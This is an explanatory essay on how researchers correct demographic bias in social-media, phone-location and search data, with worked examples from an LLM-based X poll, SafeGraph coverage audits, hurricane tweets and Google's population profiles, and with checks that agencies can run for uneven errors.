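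Suppose a sample of 900 users from County A includes 600 young people and 300 older people. The county's true rate of poor health is 22%, but the rate among these users is 16.7%. If a classifier labels 60 of the young users as older and 60 of the older users as young, it still reports 600 young and 300 older users, so a researcher who compared its totals with a reliable survey would find nothing wrong. The weights would also be correct, at 0.6 for young users and 1.8 for older users.

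But the "older" group now contains 60 young people, which lowers its rate of poor health from 30% to 26%. The "young" group's rate rises from 10% to 12%. The weighted estimate is

0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 26% = 20.4%

so weighting removes only about 70% of the error.

If the mistakes all go one way, the correction can overshoot. Suppose the classifier labels half of the older users as young and makes no other errors. Only 150 users now appear to be older, and each gets a weight of 3.6 instead of 1.8. The group labelled young has a 14% rate of poor health, so the estimate is

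0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 30% = 23.6%

The correctly labelled older users now represent the county's whole older population, while the mislabelled ones still add a little weight.

A supervised model could compensate for either error if it were the same in every county, but M3's results by language suggest that it would vary. Errors related to the outcome are the most damaging. For example, if a classifier tends to mistake healthy 70-year-olds for 50-year-olds, the older group will look sicker than it is, and the weights will magnify the difference.

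### Polling X users without asking them anything

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), a method for estimating public opinion from X, uses a language model to guess both the traits and the outcome. Cerina ran it five times during the 2024 US presidential campaign and posted the results online. The last poll, from 17 to 26 October, covered 1,054 users.

PoSSUM first searched for recent posts, using half of its search allowance on posts that mentioned the candidates and half on trending topics, to include people who care less about politics. GPT-4o then judged whether each account belonged to a real person and which state that person lived in. It also guessed the person's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote. PoSSUM kept a user only if the sample was still short of people of that kind. For example, it might still be short of two Black men over 65 with low incomes who had voted Democratic.

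PoSSUM collected more posts from each person it kept, up to 20 for those found through political posts and up to 40 for the rest. GPT-4o then estimated each person's full set of traits and 2024 vote. It had to explain each answer before giving it and score how speculative the answer was. Because small changes in wording can alter the results, Cerina asked about the vote in four ways and took the most common answer.

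The final step, MRP, adjusted for each state's demographic mix and 2020 vote. Like the Xbox poll, it could therefore use past vote, which predicts a new vote far better than age or income does. But the Xbox players reported their own past votes, while in PoSSUM, GPT-4o inferred both the 2020 and 2024 votes from the same profile and posts. If someone sounds like a Trump supporter, GPT-4o will tend to answer Trump for both years, so the data may contain too few people who changed their vote.

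PoSSUM gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning and picked the right winner in Washington, DC, and every state except Nevada. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the result.

The estimated margins between the two main candidates were less accurate, with a typical error of 7.3 percentage points across all contests but only about 3 points in the seven swing states. Most of the large errors were in one-sided states, where the estimates were too close to the national average. PoSSUM's 90% intervals contained the real margin only 61% of the time.

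PoSSUM also missed one of the main stories of the election, the shift of Hispanic voters towards the Republicans. The average of conventional polls put the shift since 2020 at about 19 points, while PoSSUM put it at 1 point. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labelled many conservative Hispanic users as white, partly because it assumed that members of minorities don't vote Republican. If so, the labelling errors depended on vote choice, which the poll was trying to measure. The results of Yang and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues make this plausible, since OpenAI's models confused Hispanic with white users in one test and GPT-4o was poor at identifying conservatives in the other.

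PoSSUM also overestimated support for minor candidates across all five polls, by 3.6 points for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points for Cornel West. Kennedy had been polling well when GPT-4o's training data ended, and he later endorsed Trump, so the model may have relied on old information when a user's posts didn't make their preference clear.

### How much did the X users add to the 2020 result?

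PoSSUM's 50 correct predictions out of 51 are less impressive than they sound, because most states vote the same way from one election to the next. Only six states changed hands in 2024: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Copying the 2020 winners would have given the right result in the other 45 contests, only five fewer than PoSSUM.

PoSSUM also used the 2020 results. One of the four versions of the prompt gave GPT-4o the 2020 result in the user's state. Past results determined which users PoSSUM kept, the population counts it weighted to, and several terms in the final model.

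All six states moved in the same direction, so a slightly better baseline is easy to build. PoSSUM estimated that the national margin had shifted 2.5 points towards the Republicans since 2020. Shifting every state's 2020 margin by that amount also gives the right winner in 50 contests, all but Michigan. The table compares these predictions using the official results for both years, with errors in percentage points.

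| Prediction | Correct winners, out of 51 | Typical error in margin, all contests | Typical error, seven swing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 2020 margins | 45 | about 5 | about 4 |
| Copy 2020 and add PoSSUM's national shift | 50 | about 3 | about 2 |
| PoSSUM's own state estimates | 50 | 7.3 | about 3 |

Across all contests, copying the 2020 margins was more accurate than using PoSSUM. PoSSUM did provide useful evidence that the country had moved towards the Republicans, and its estimate of the shift was slightly closer to the truth than the 1.9 points from YouGov, an established polling company. But the real shift was 5.9 points, and PoSSUM's calculations left a 14% chance that the country had moved towards the Democrats. Its estimates of how individual states differed from the national trend seem to have made its predictions worse.

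PoSSUM compares better with other pollsters, who also made large errors. In the states it shared with each pollster, its typical error was 3.3 points smaller than CNN's and 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's, but 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's.

Nobody has checked whether GPT-4o was right about the individual users. Cerina acknowledges that the language model might have done as well with a list of demographic profiles and no posts. A researcher could test this by running the same procedure without the posts, and could check the model's answers about individuals by surveying some of the users. The original procedure can't be repeated exactly because OpenAI has since changed the model, and newer models may have been trained on the 2024 results.

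Estimates of county health could not rely on past data in the same way, because few traits predict a person's health as well as their last vote predicts their next one.

### The privacy cost of a correction

Every correction that relies on inferred traits requires researchers to profile people who never disclosed them. PoSSUM's instructions required GPT-4o to give an answer for every trait, including race, income and past vote, even when the profile said nothing about them. The users did not know they were in a poll. Cerina calls the method "unobtrusive", which helps measurement because people can't adjust their answers, but they also can't decline to take part.

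Alizadeh and colleagues warn that governments or advertisers could use the same tools to target people cheaply. In their tests, GPT-4o, o3 and a version of Meta's Llama never refused to profile a user and needed only a username. The models even gave answers for suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were visible. The researchers note that European data protection law gives people the right to know about such profiling and to object to it, and they recommend that companies limit this use of their models to approved research.

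Cerina kept using an old version of GPT-4o throughout the campaign because newer versions refused too many of the requests. These refusals protect users, but they also prevent researchers from correcting their samples.

Researchers can limit the harm by deleting the individual labels once they have the totals for each county, and by using less intrusive data. In the GPT-5 test, adding photographs raised accuracy by 6 percentage points for age and 5 for race, and a researcher might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify analysing people's faces. But a classifier accurate enough to produce good weights can still identify, say, most of the older Black women in a list of accounts.

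### Corrections that use data companies already hold

Phone companies and platforms have some information about their customers, so researchers who work with them don't always have to guess it. In the Santiago study that applied MRP to phone records, the company had already classified its customers by income. Ferres and Gauvin found that the richest group was the most underrepresented, with records covering about 2% of its members, compared with 7% of the next group down.

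MRP lowered the estimated average travel range by about 17%, whereas weighting the income groups to match the population would have raised it from 24.2 to about 24.9 km. This study had no ground truth, unlike those of European populations and the US election, so we can't tell which estimate is closer to how far people in Santiago really travel.

Ferres and Gauvin also tried a version of the model that used only customers' locations, not their income or gender. It estimated 19.4 km, close to the full model's 20.2 km, and they conclude that MRP can be useful even when researchers don't know who the users are. That would be good for privacy, but the comparison shows only that two versions of the same model roughly agree. Ferres and Gauvin tested the full model on the same company's customers in municipalities it had not seen, and its predictions for small groups were typically off by a factor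 of two. Even perfect predictions in that test would show only that the model can predict the travel of the company's other customers, not of people who use another company.

A platform can protect its users further by releasing only counts. *Social Media Data for Population Mapping* (Andrich, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses counts of Facebook users in the Philippines to estimate each municipality's population for disaster relief. The counts cover about 4.7 million people who had agreed to share their location, in a country of 109 million. Meta, which owns Facebook, reports the counts for map squares roughly 5 km across and hides any below 10.

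That protection also creates bias. On the night the team studied, 37% of the squares with any settlement had no figure, and nearly all of these were rural. Ignoring the gaps would underestimate the number of users there, while averaging only the nights with a figure would overestimate it, because only the higher counts appear. The team treated each gap as a number between 0 and 9 and estimated the average count that best explained both the visible figures and the gaps. This added only 0.4% to the total number of users, but it provided counts for 5.5% more rural municipalities. Meta never released any figure for most of the squares with gaps, so the estimates for those squares depend heavily on the team's assumptions.

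A second model then predicts what share of each municipality's residents appear in the Facebook data, based on how urban it is, how brightly lit it is at night and what proportion of its residents are of working age. Dividing the number of users by this share gives the population estimate. If a municipality has 2,000 users and the model predicts a share of 4%, the estimate is 50,000 residents. If the real share is 5%, the municipality has only 40,000.

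Andrich and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of the municipalities and checked it against the 2020 census in the rest. At best, the typical error in the predicted share was about 18% in urban areas and 24% in rural ones. This did not require inferring anything about individual users. But in most municipalities, the headcount from the census five years earlier would probably have been more accurate than the model, because the country's population grew by only about 8% between 2015 and 2020.

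The Facebook counts would be more useful when people move suddenly. They fell sharply in the province of Bulacan in November 2020, when residents fled Typhoon Vamco, a change no census could have recorded. To convert such a fall into a number of people, relief workers would have to assume that the share of residents who appear in the data had stayed the same. But in 2021 the counts drifted down across much of the country, probably more because people changed how they used Facebook than because they moved. The team tested the model on municipalities it had held back, but only for a single night in May 2020, so the test doesn't show how quickly the model goes out of date.

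## What happens when public agencies use such predictions?

An error in a prediction matters most when an agency uses the prediction to decide who gets something. In the hypothetical County C, where few older people use the platform, the model predicts that 17.5% of adults are in poor health, although the true figure is 22%. If a state pays for a new clinic in every county with a predicted rate above 20%, County A gets one and County C does not, even though residents of the two counties are equally ill.

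Without a cutoff, the same mistake happens more gradually. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people who need a test, and an agency's data cover 4% of them in the first and 2.5% in the second. The agency sees 40 people and 25, so it sends 62% of its tests to the first neighbourhood and 38% to the second, instead of half to each. In general,

area's share of the supply = (its need × its coverage) ÷ (sum of need × coverage over all areas)

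If the data covered only 1% of people in both places, the split would be right. Low coverage harms this kind of decision only when coverage differs between places.

Researchers have documented that agencies used such data and that it covered some groups poorly. In the cases below, the resulting harm is either simulated or feared.

### Checking phone data against voter records

SafeGraph, a company that sells location data, collected records from about 47 million US phones through apps whose users had agreed to share their location. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it released much of this data free as counts of visits to particular places. According to *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020), the CDC used the counts to study whether social-distancing measures worked. The California governor's office and several cities, including Los Angeles and San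 Francisco, used them to make policy, for example by judging the risk of transmission in specific areas and buildings.

SafeGraph had compared its data with the census and called the data "well-sampled across demographic categories". But the comparison could not show whether phone owners in a neighbourhood had the same racial mix as its residents. SafeGraph didn't know who owned the phones, so it gave each one the racial mix of the neighbourhood where it spent most nights. If half of a neighbourhood's residents were Black, SafeGraph would treat half of its phones there as belonging to Black people, even if nearly all the owners were white.

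A better test needs an independent count of who visited a place, which hardly ever exists for a shop or a park. It does exist for polling places. Coston's team took the records of North Carolina's 2018 general election, which show who voted in person on the day, with each voter's age and race. They matched 539,607 voters at 558 polling places to SafeGraph's counts, leaving out schools because the ordinary traffic there was too erratic. Then they calculated

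coverage = (phones on election day − average phones on the days before and after) ÷ voters

Suppose SafeGraph recorded 60 phones at a fire station on election day, 30 the day before and 34 the day after. The average for the days before and after is 32, so the election brought 28 extra phones. If 1,000 people voted there, the data covered 2.8% of voters.

Coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −.14) and where more were not white (−.11). To check whether SafeGraph's counts were simply unusual in the buildings where older people vote, the team repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. Both correlations were lower on election day than on any of those weekdays.

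These correlations are weak, partly because the counts for single places are noisy. Polling places with 20 extra phones had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters. Such noise tends to cancel out over many places, but a skew does not. Coston and colleagues show this by simulating an agency that hands out supplies such as masks in proportion to phone traffic. They split the polling places at the median for age and for race, and compared this allocation with one based on the number of voters.

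| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded shares.) By the formula above, coverage in the first group must have been about twice that in the last. The two middle differences are small enough to be due to chance.

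Nobody has shown that a city handed out masks this way. The simulation covers one state on one day, more than a year before the pandemic, and uses voters as a stand-in for people who need masks. COVID-19 was more dangerous for older people and hit several minority groups harder, so a distribution based on medical need would probably have given the last group more than 21%, which would make its shortfall larger. The results show that phones were undercounted in places where many older, non-white people voted, but not whose phones were missing.

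This problem probably affected the CDC's use less, because the agency was studying how movement changed after stay-at-home orders. A skew that stays the same does less damage to a comparison over time than to a decision about which neighbourhood gets a testing site, which differences in coverage affect directly.

### Did hurricane relief follow the tweets?

After a storm, officials need to know within hours where the damage is, and tweets are available sooner than inspectors' reports. *Nowcasting Disaster Damage* (2015) examined Twitter activity in 50 US metropolitan areas around the time of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the north-east in October 2012. Activity per person correlated strongly with economic damage per person, so it could serve as an early estimate of damage.

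Economic damage is an imperfect measure of need, however. A flood that ruins a $600,000 house and one that ruins a $150,000 house may leave the same number of people homeless. Better-off places might have both more damage in dollars and more people tweeting about it, which would strengthen the correlation between tweets and damage without helping anyone find the people most in need. Dividing tweets by population doesn't solve this, because it doesn't adjust for the share of residents who tweet. *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction*, a study of Hurricane Harvey, uses this method, comparing each county's tweets per 10,000 residents with flood depth and damage.

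Some evidence suggests that people in poorer places tweet less about storms. Zou, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, summarise work by Wang and others on Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which found more storm-related tweeting in physically exposed communities but less in socially vulnerable ones. Similar work on Hurricane Isaac, the same year, found that counties with more storm-related tweeting were generally better off.

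Zou's team found the opposite for tweets requesting rescue. When Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, the city's emergency line, which normally takes about 8,000 calls a day, received more than 56,000 in 15 hours. Some people who couldn't get through posted their addresses on Twitter. From 47 million tweets about the storm, the researchers picked out 3,062 that contained a local zip code, read them all, and found 1,865 rescue requests listing 824 distinct addresses. Neighbourhoods where a larger share of households asked for help tended to have lower incomes (r = −.14), fewer graduates (−.18) and more Black residents (.28).

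The correlations are hard to interpret because they include only the 374 neighbourhoods, out of 3,333, that sent at least one request. Of those, 251 sent exactly one, so their "share of households" is one divided by the number of households, and mostly measures how small the neighbourhood is. The pattern doesn't depend entirely on these neighbourhoods, because it was stronger among the 64 with three or more requests, at −.29 for income and .45 for Black residents. But the correlations leave out neighbourhoods with no requests, so they can't show whether there were poor, flooded neighbourhoods where nobody tweeted. The researchers also kept only tweets in English, which may be one reason they found no relationship with the share of Hispanic residents.

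The two sets of findings can still both be right. Someone stuck on a roof has a much stronger reason to post than someone watching the rain, so a count of all storm tweets may favour richer places while pleas for help come more from poorer ones. An agency using such counts would have to know whether they covered all storm tweets or only pleas for help.

It is reasonable to fear that poor areas will lose relief because they tweet less, but there is no clear evidence that officials in Houston or during Sandy divided staff between areas according to how much each one tweeted. In both storms, people searched Twitter for problems. Rescuers in Houston used tweets as calls for help from particular addresses. Volunteers searched for these requests by hand, and more than half had no hashtag that would have made them easier to find. There was no official way to ask for rescue on Twitter, and people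 who tried it didn't know whether anyone was coming. *Evolution of a Search* describes the use of Twitter searches during Sandy, when the US health department sent more than 2,300 staff to help with the response.

### Google's numerical profiles of places

A health department could use the Population Dynamics Foundation Model, built by Google researchers, much more directly. It condenses what people in an area search for, what kinds of businesses and services are there, how busy those are, and the local weather and air quality into a few hundred numbers. The department can then feed these numbers into its own model to predict whatever it wants.

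The forerunner used only search data. For *Community search signatures as foundation features for human-centered geospatial modeling*, Sun, Kamath and colleagues (2024) counted how often people in each US zip code made each of 1,000 common searches in July 2022. They scaled each zip code's counts to add up to 100, then used ridge regression to predict 21 health measures, such as the rates of diabetes and smoking. R² averaged .74 in counties held out of training.

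That figure is for zip codes with more than 3,000 people, which hold over 95% of the population. For all zip codes, the average was .61. Google doesn't log search data for the least populated places, so the researchers gave those places the median values of their county. A small town with unusual problems would therefore look typical of its county.

Both numbers also call for caution because the 21 health measures come from the CDC's PLACES project, whose figures are themselves estimates based largely on residents' demographics. A high R² therefore shows that searches reveal what kind of people live in a place, but it is much weaker evidence that they reveal illness. If pollution had made one town far sicker than its demographics suggest, PLACES might miss much of the excess, and a search model that also missed it would be scored as accurate. Agarwal, Sun and colleagues (2024) list this limitation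 in *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model*.

Their fuller model, with maps, busyness and weather added, reached an average R² of .73 on the same health measures across all zip codes. This fell to .58 when they held whole states out of training. When they trained the model on county figures and used it to distinguish zip codes within a county, its predictions had an average correlation of .46 with the official estimates. A city health department choosing between its own neighbourhoods would face that harder task.

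### Five tests on real health problems

*Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) reports five tests that Google and outside health researchers ran on the profiles. In four of them, the researchers predicted official counts or survey answers, which avoids much of the trouble with PLACES.

| What they predicted | Starting point | Effect of adding the profiles |
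|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccination in 146 US counties near Canada | Profiles of the US counties | Adding profiles of nearby Canadian areas raised R² from .16 to .22 |
| Deaths from cardiovascular disease in 3,091 US counties in 2023 | Population and past deaths | Average error fell from 26.2 deaths to 18.7 |
| Dengue cases a month ahead in about 2,450 Mexican municipalities | Past cases, weather and population | Better on average, but no better in 52% of municipalities |
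| Cholera outbreaks within 8 weeks in 403 Congolese health zones | Past cases, population and season | Of the five zones ranked highest each week, 2.1 had outbreaks instead of 1.8 |
| Postpartum depression among 332,970 US mothers | State, education, smoking, weight and marital status | The chance of ranking an affected mother above an unaffected one rose from .62 by .002 |

Vaccination is the exception, as its "official" rates are estimated from an online survey of parents, using multilevel regression and post-stratification. Parents who are rarely online may be missing from both the search data and the survey figures used to check it.

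The profiles improved dengue forecasts on average because large gains where dengue was already spreading outweighed small losses in many places with little dengue. That may be a good tradeoff for a mosquito-control programme, since a slightly high forecast for a town with no cases does little harm.

Only the depression test looked directly at demographic gaps. The researchers compared how well the models worked for mothers grouped by race, ethnicity and urban or rural residence, and identified 21 gaps before the final test. Adding the profiles closed none of them. The largest gap was for Asian mothers. Under a rule meant to detect 80% of all cases, the models detected only about 40% of cases among these mothers, with or without the profiles.

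The profiles were unlikely to help because the survey recorded only each mother's state and whether she lived in an urban or rural area. That gave 87 possible locations, and every mother in a location got the same profile. A profile can raise or lower the estimates for rural Georgia as a whole, but it can do very little to show which mothers there are depressed. The profiles improved predictions only about 15% as much as knowing each mother's income and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had paid for the birth.

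The profiles changed how many rural mothers the model flagged, but whether that number rose or fell depended on the screening rule. If clinics followed up the 20% of mothers with the highest estimated risk, the model with profiles would find about 5,640 more rural cases a year, along with 23,474 more false alarms among rural mothers. Fewer urban mothers would then be followed up. With the 80% rule, the model would find about 1,700 fewer rural cases and avoid about 17,700 false alarms. These are projections from survey data, and no clinic screened anyone this way. But they show that an agency can't tell which group a model will favour until it has chosen the rule for acting on its predictions.

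### People who seldom search or are offline

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the cholera test took place, 19.7% of people used the internet in 2024. Searches were so sparse that the researchers had to pool six months of data, compared with the one month that is enough elsewhere, and condense it with a simpler method. Muslim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how quickly the profiles could reflect a sudden crisis, when an aid agency would most want them.

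Sparse online data may also have weakened predictions in Nigeria. Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *Earth AI*, extended the profiles to 17 countries and tested how well they predicted features that satellites or global maps can supply everywhere. For population density, R² averaged .88 across all the countries but was .52 in Nigeria, the lowest. They don't explain the difference, which could have other causes. The weaker result matters because the profiles can change health estimates a great deal. In a preliminary study of polio in Nigeria that Bell and colleagues cite, adding the profiles more than doubled or more than halved the estimated risk in 18% of local government areas.

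The researchers scale each area's search counts to add up to 100, which also hides how many people are missing from the search data. A town where 90% of adults search and one where 30% do can have identical search profiles if the people who search want the same things. The maps and weather data cover places where people are offline, but they don't show what those people are worried about or suffering from.

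The profiles improved the cholera forecasts overall, and most of all in the 15 zones where cholera was already common. Muslim's team split their results by outbreak history, not by internet access, so it is an open question whether the forecasts improved less in the less connected zones.

### What would the agency use otherwise?

It would be unfair to hold these predictions to a standard that official data don't meet. Complete US county figures for deaths from cardiovascular disease arrive one to two years late. For counties with fewer than 65,000 people, the Census Bureau's main survey of incomes and jobs has to pool five years of answers. Sun and colleagues point out that surveys and censuses also miss some groups and places. In Houston, the federal flood maps were the official guide to risk, but 341 of the 691 rescue requests tweeted from mapped areas came from zones with the lowest risk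 rating. Despite their faults as a sample, the tweets located people whom the maps would not have.

In the official cholera data, a Congolese health zone that sent no report for a week looks the same as one with no cases, and the researchers had to count both as zero. A zone where the clinic has closed because of fighting could therefore appear free of cholera. A model trained on these records may learn to predict outbreaks mainly where someone is there to report them, and the test would not reveal this error because it uses the same records.

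The useful comparison for such predictions is with whatever the agency would otherwise use. Muslim and colleagues tested this for cardiovascular deaths. When past deaths were available for every county, the average error was 19.1 deaths for a model with ten census measures, 18.7 with the profiles, and 18.5 with both. These differences are too small to matter, and in a second type of model neither source helped much. When the researchers hid some counties' past deaths as well, the census measures did slightly better than the profiles (42.1 against 45.0), though that difference could be chance.

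Profiles that only match the census would still be valuable if they were more current, since Google can update them every month. The evidence that updating helps is mixed. In the dengue test, profiles from October 2023 and October 2025 worked equally well, which suggests that they mostly describe lasting features of a place. The researchers call the advantage of monthly updates a hypothesis. Bell's team, however, found that up-to-date profiles were better than fixed ones at estimating the share of emergency visits for COVID-19, flu or another respiratory virus, especially in autumn and winter.

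By contrast, a city that wants to distribute masks by population already has census counts for every neighbourhood, and these include older people whether or not they carry a phone. Phone data would be worth the loss in coverage only if it added enough useful information, such as where people gather during the day.

### Checks an agency can run

An agency should start by calculating the error separately for different kinds of places, and keeping its sign:

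average error for a group = sum of (prediction − official figure) ÷ number of places in the group

Suppose a model's predictions of poor health are half a point too high on average in 80 urban counties and 2 points too low in 20 rural ones. The average error over all 100 counties is zero, and the predictions could still correlate strongly with actual health, but the rural counties would lose money under a formula that gives more to counties with worse predicted health. The same calculation works for counties grouped by median age, income or the share of homes with internet access.

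Checks should also combine traits, because checking one at a time can hide much of a problem. In the mask simulation, polling places with older voters would together have received about 18% less than their share, and so would those with a smaller proportion of white voters. For places in both groups, the shortfall was 37%. Combining traits produces many small groups, though, and some will show large gaps by chance. To guard against this, the researchers in the depression study looked for gaps in one part of the data, then tested those gaps once on mothers they had set aside. They would count a gap as closed only if the improvement was statistically clear and no other group's detection rate fell by more than 2 percentage points.

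Next, the agency can test its decision rule on past data, as Coston and colleagues did. If it plans to fund every county above a cutoff, it should count the counties truly above the cutoff that the model would have missed, and check whether they were mostly poor or rural. It should then do the same with its existing method. A new model that misses 15% of high-need rural counties is worse than an old method that missed 5%, but better than one that missed 40%.

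An agency could also ask the supplier to mark every area whose search data are missing or filled in from the surrounding county, and treat predictions there as guesses. Coston's team would like companies such as SafeGraph to disclose which apps their data come from, since a researcher who knew that many of the phones belonged to Snapchat users could adjust for their ages.

When a check finds a gap, one response is to weight the data, but this requires knowing the demographic mix of the people in it, which buyers of phone data usually don't know. A simpler response is not to use the model to allocate services. Muslim's team suggest that a screening programme decide openly how many follow-up places go to rural and urban mothers, and use questionnaires rather than area profiles to decide which mothers need them.

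All of these checks depend on the official figure being right, and it is least likely to be right for people who are hard to reach by any means. If a migrant community is missing from both the searches and the health survey, the prediction for its area may appear to have no error. Detecting the error takes fieldwork, such as a small random survey in which interviewers visit homes in a few of the places with the least data. Such a survey is slow and costs more per answer than any search log, but it only has to be large enough to show whether the model is badly wrong there.
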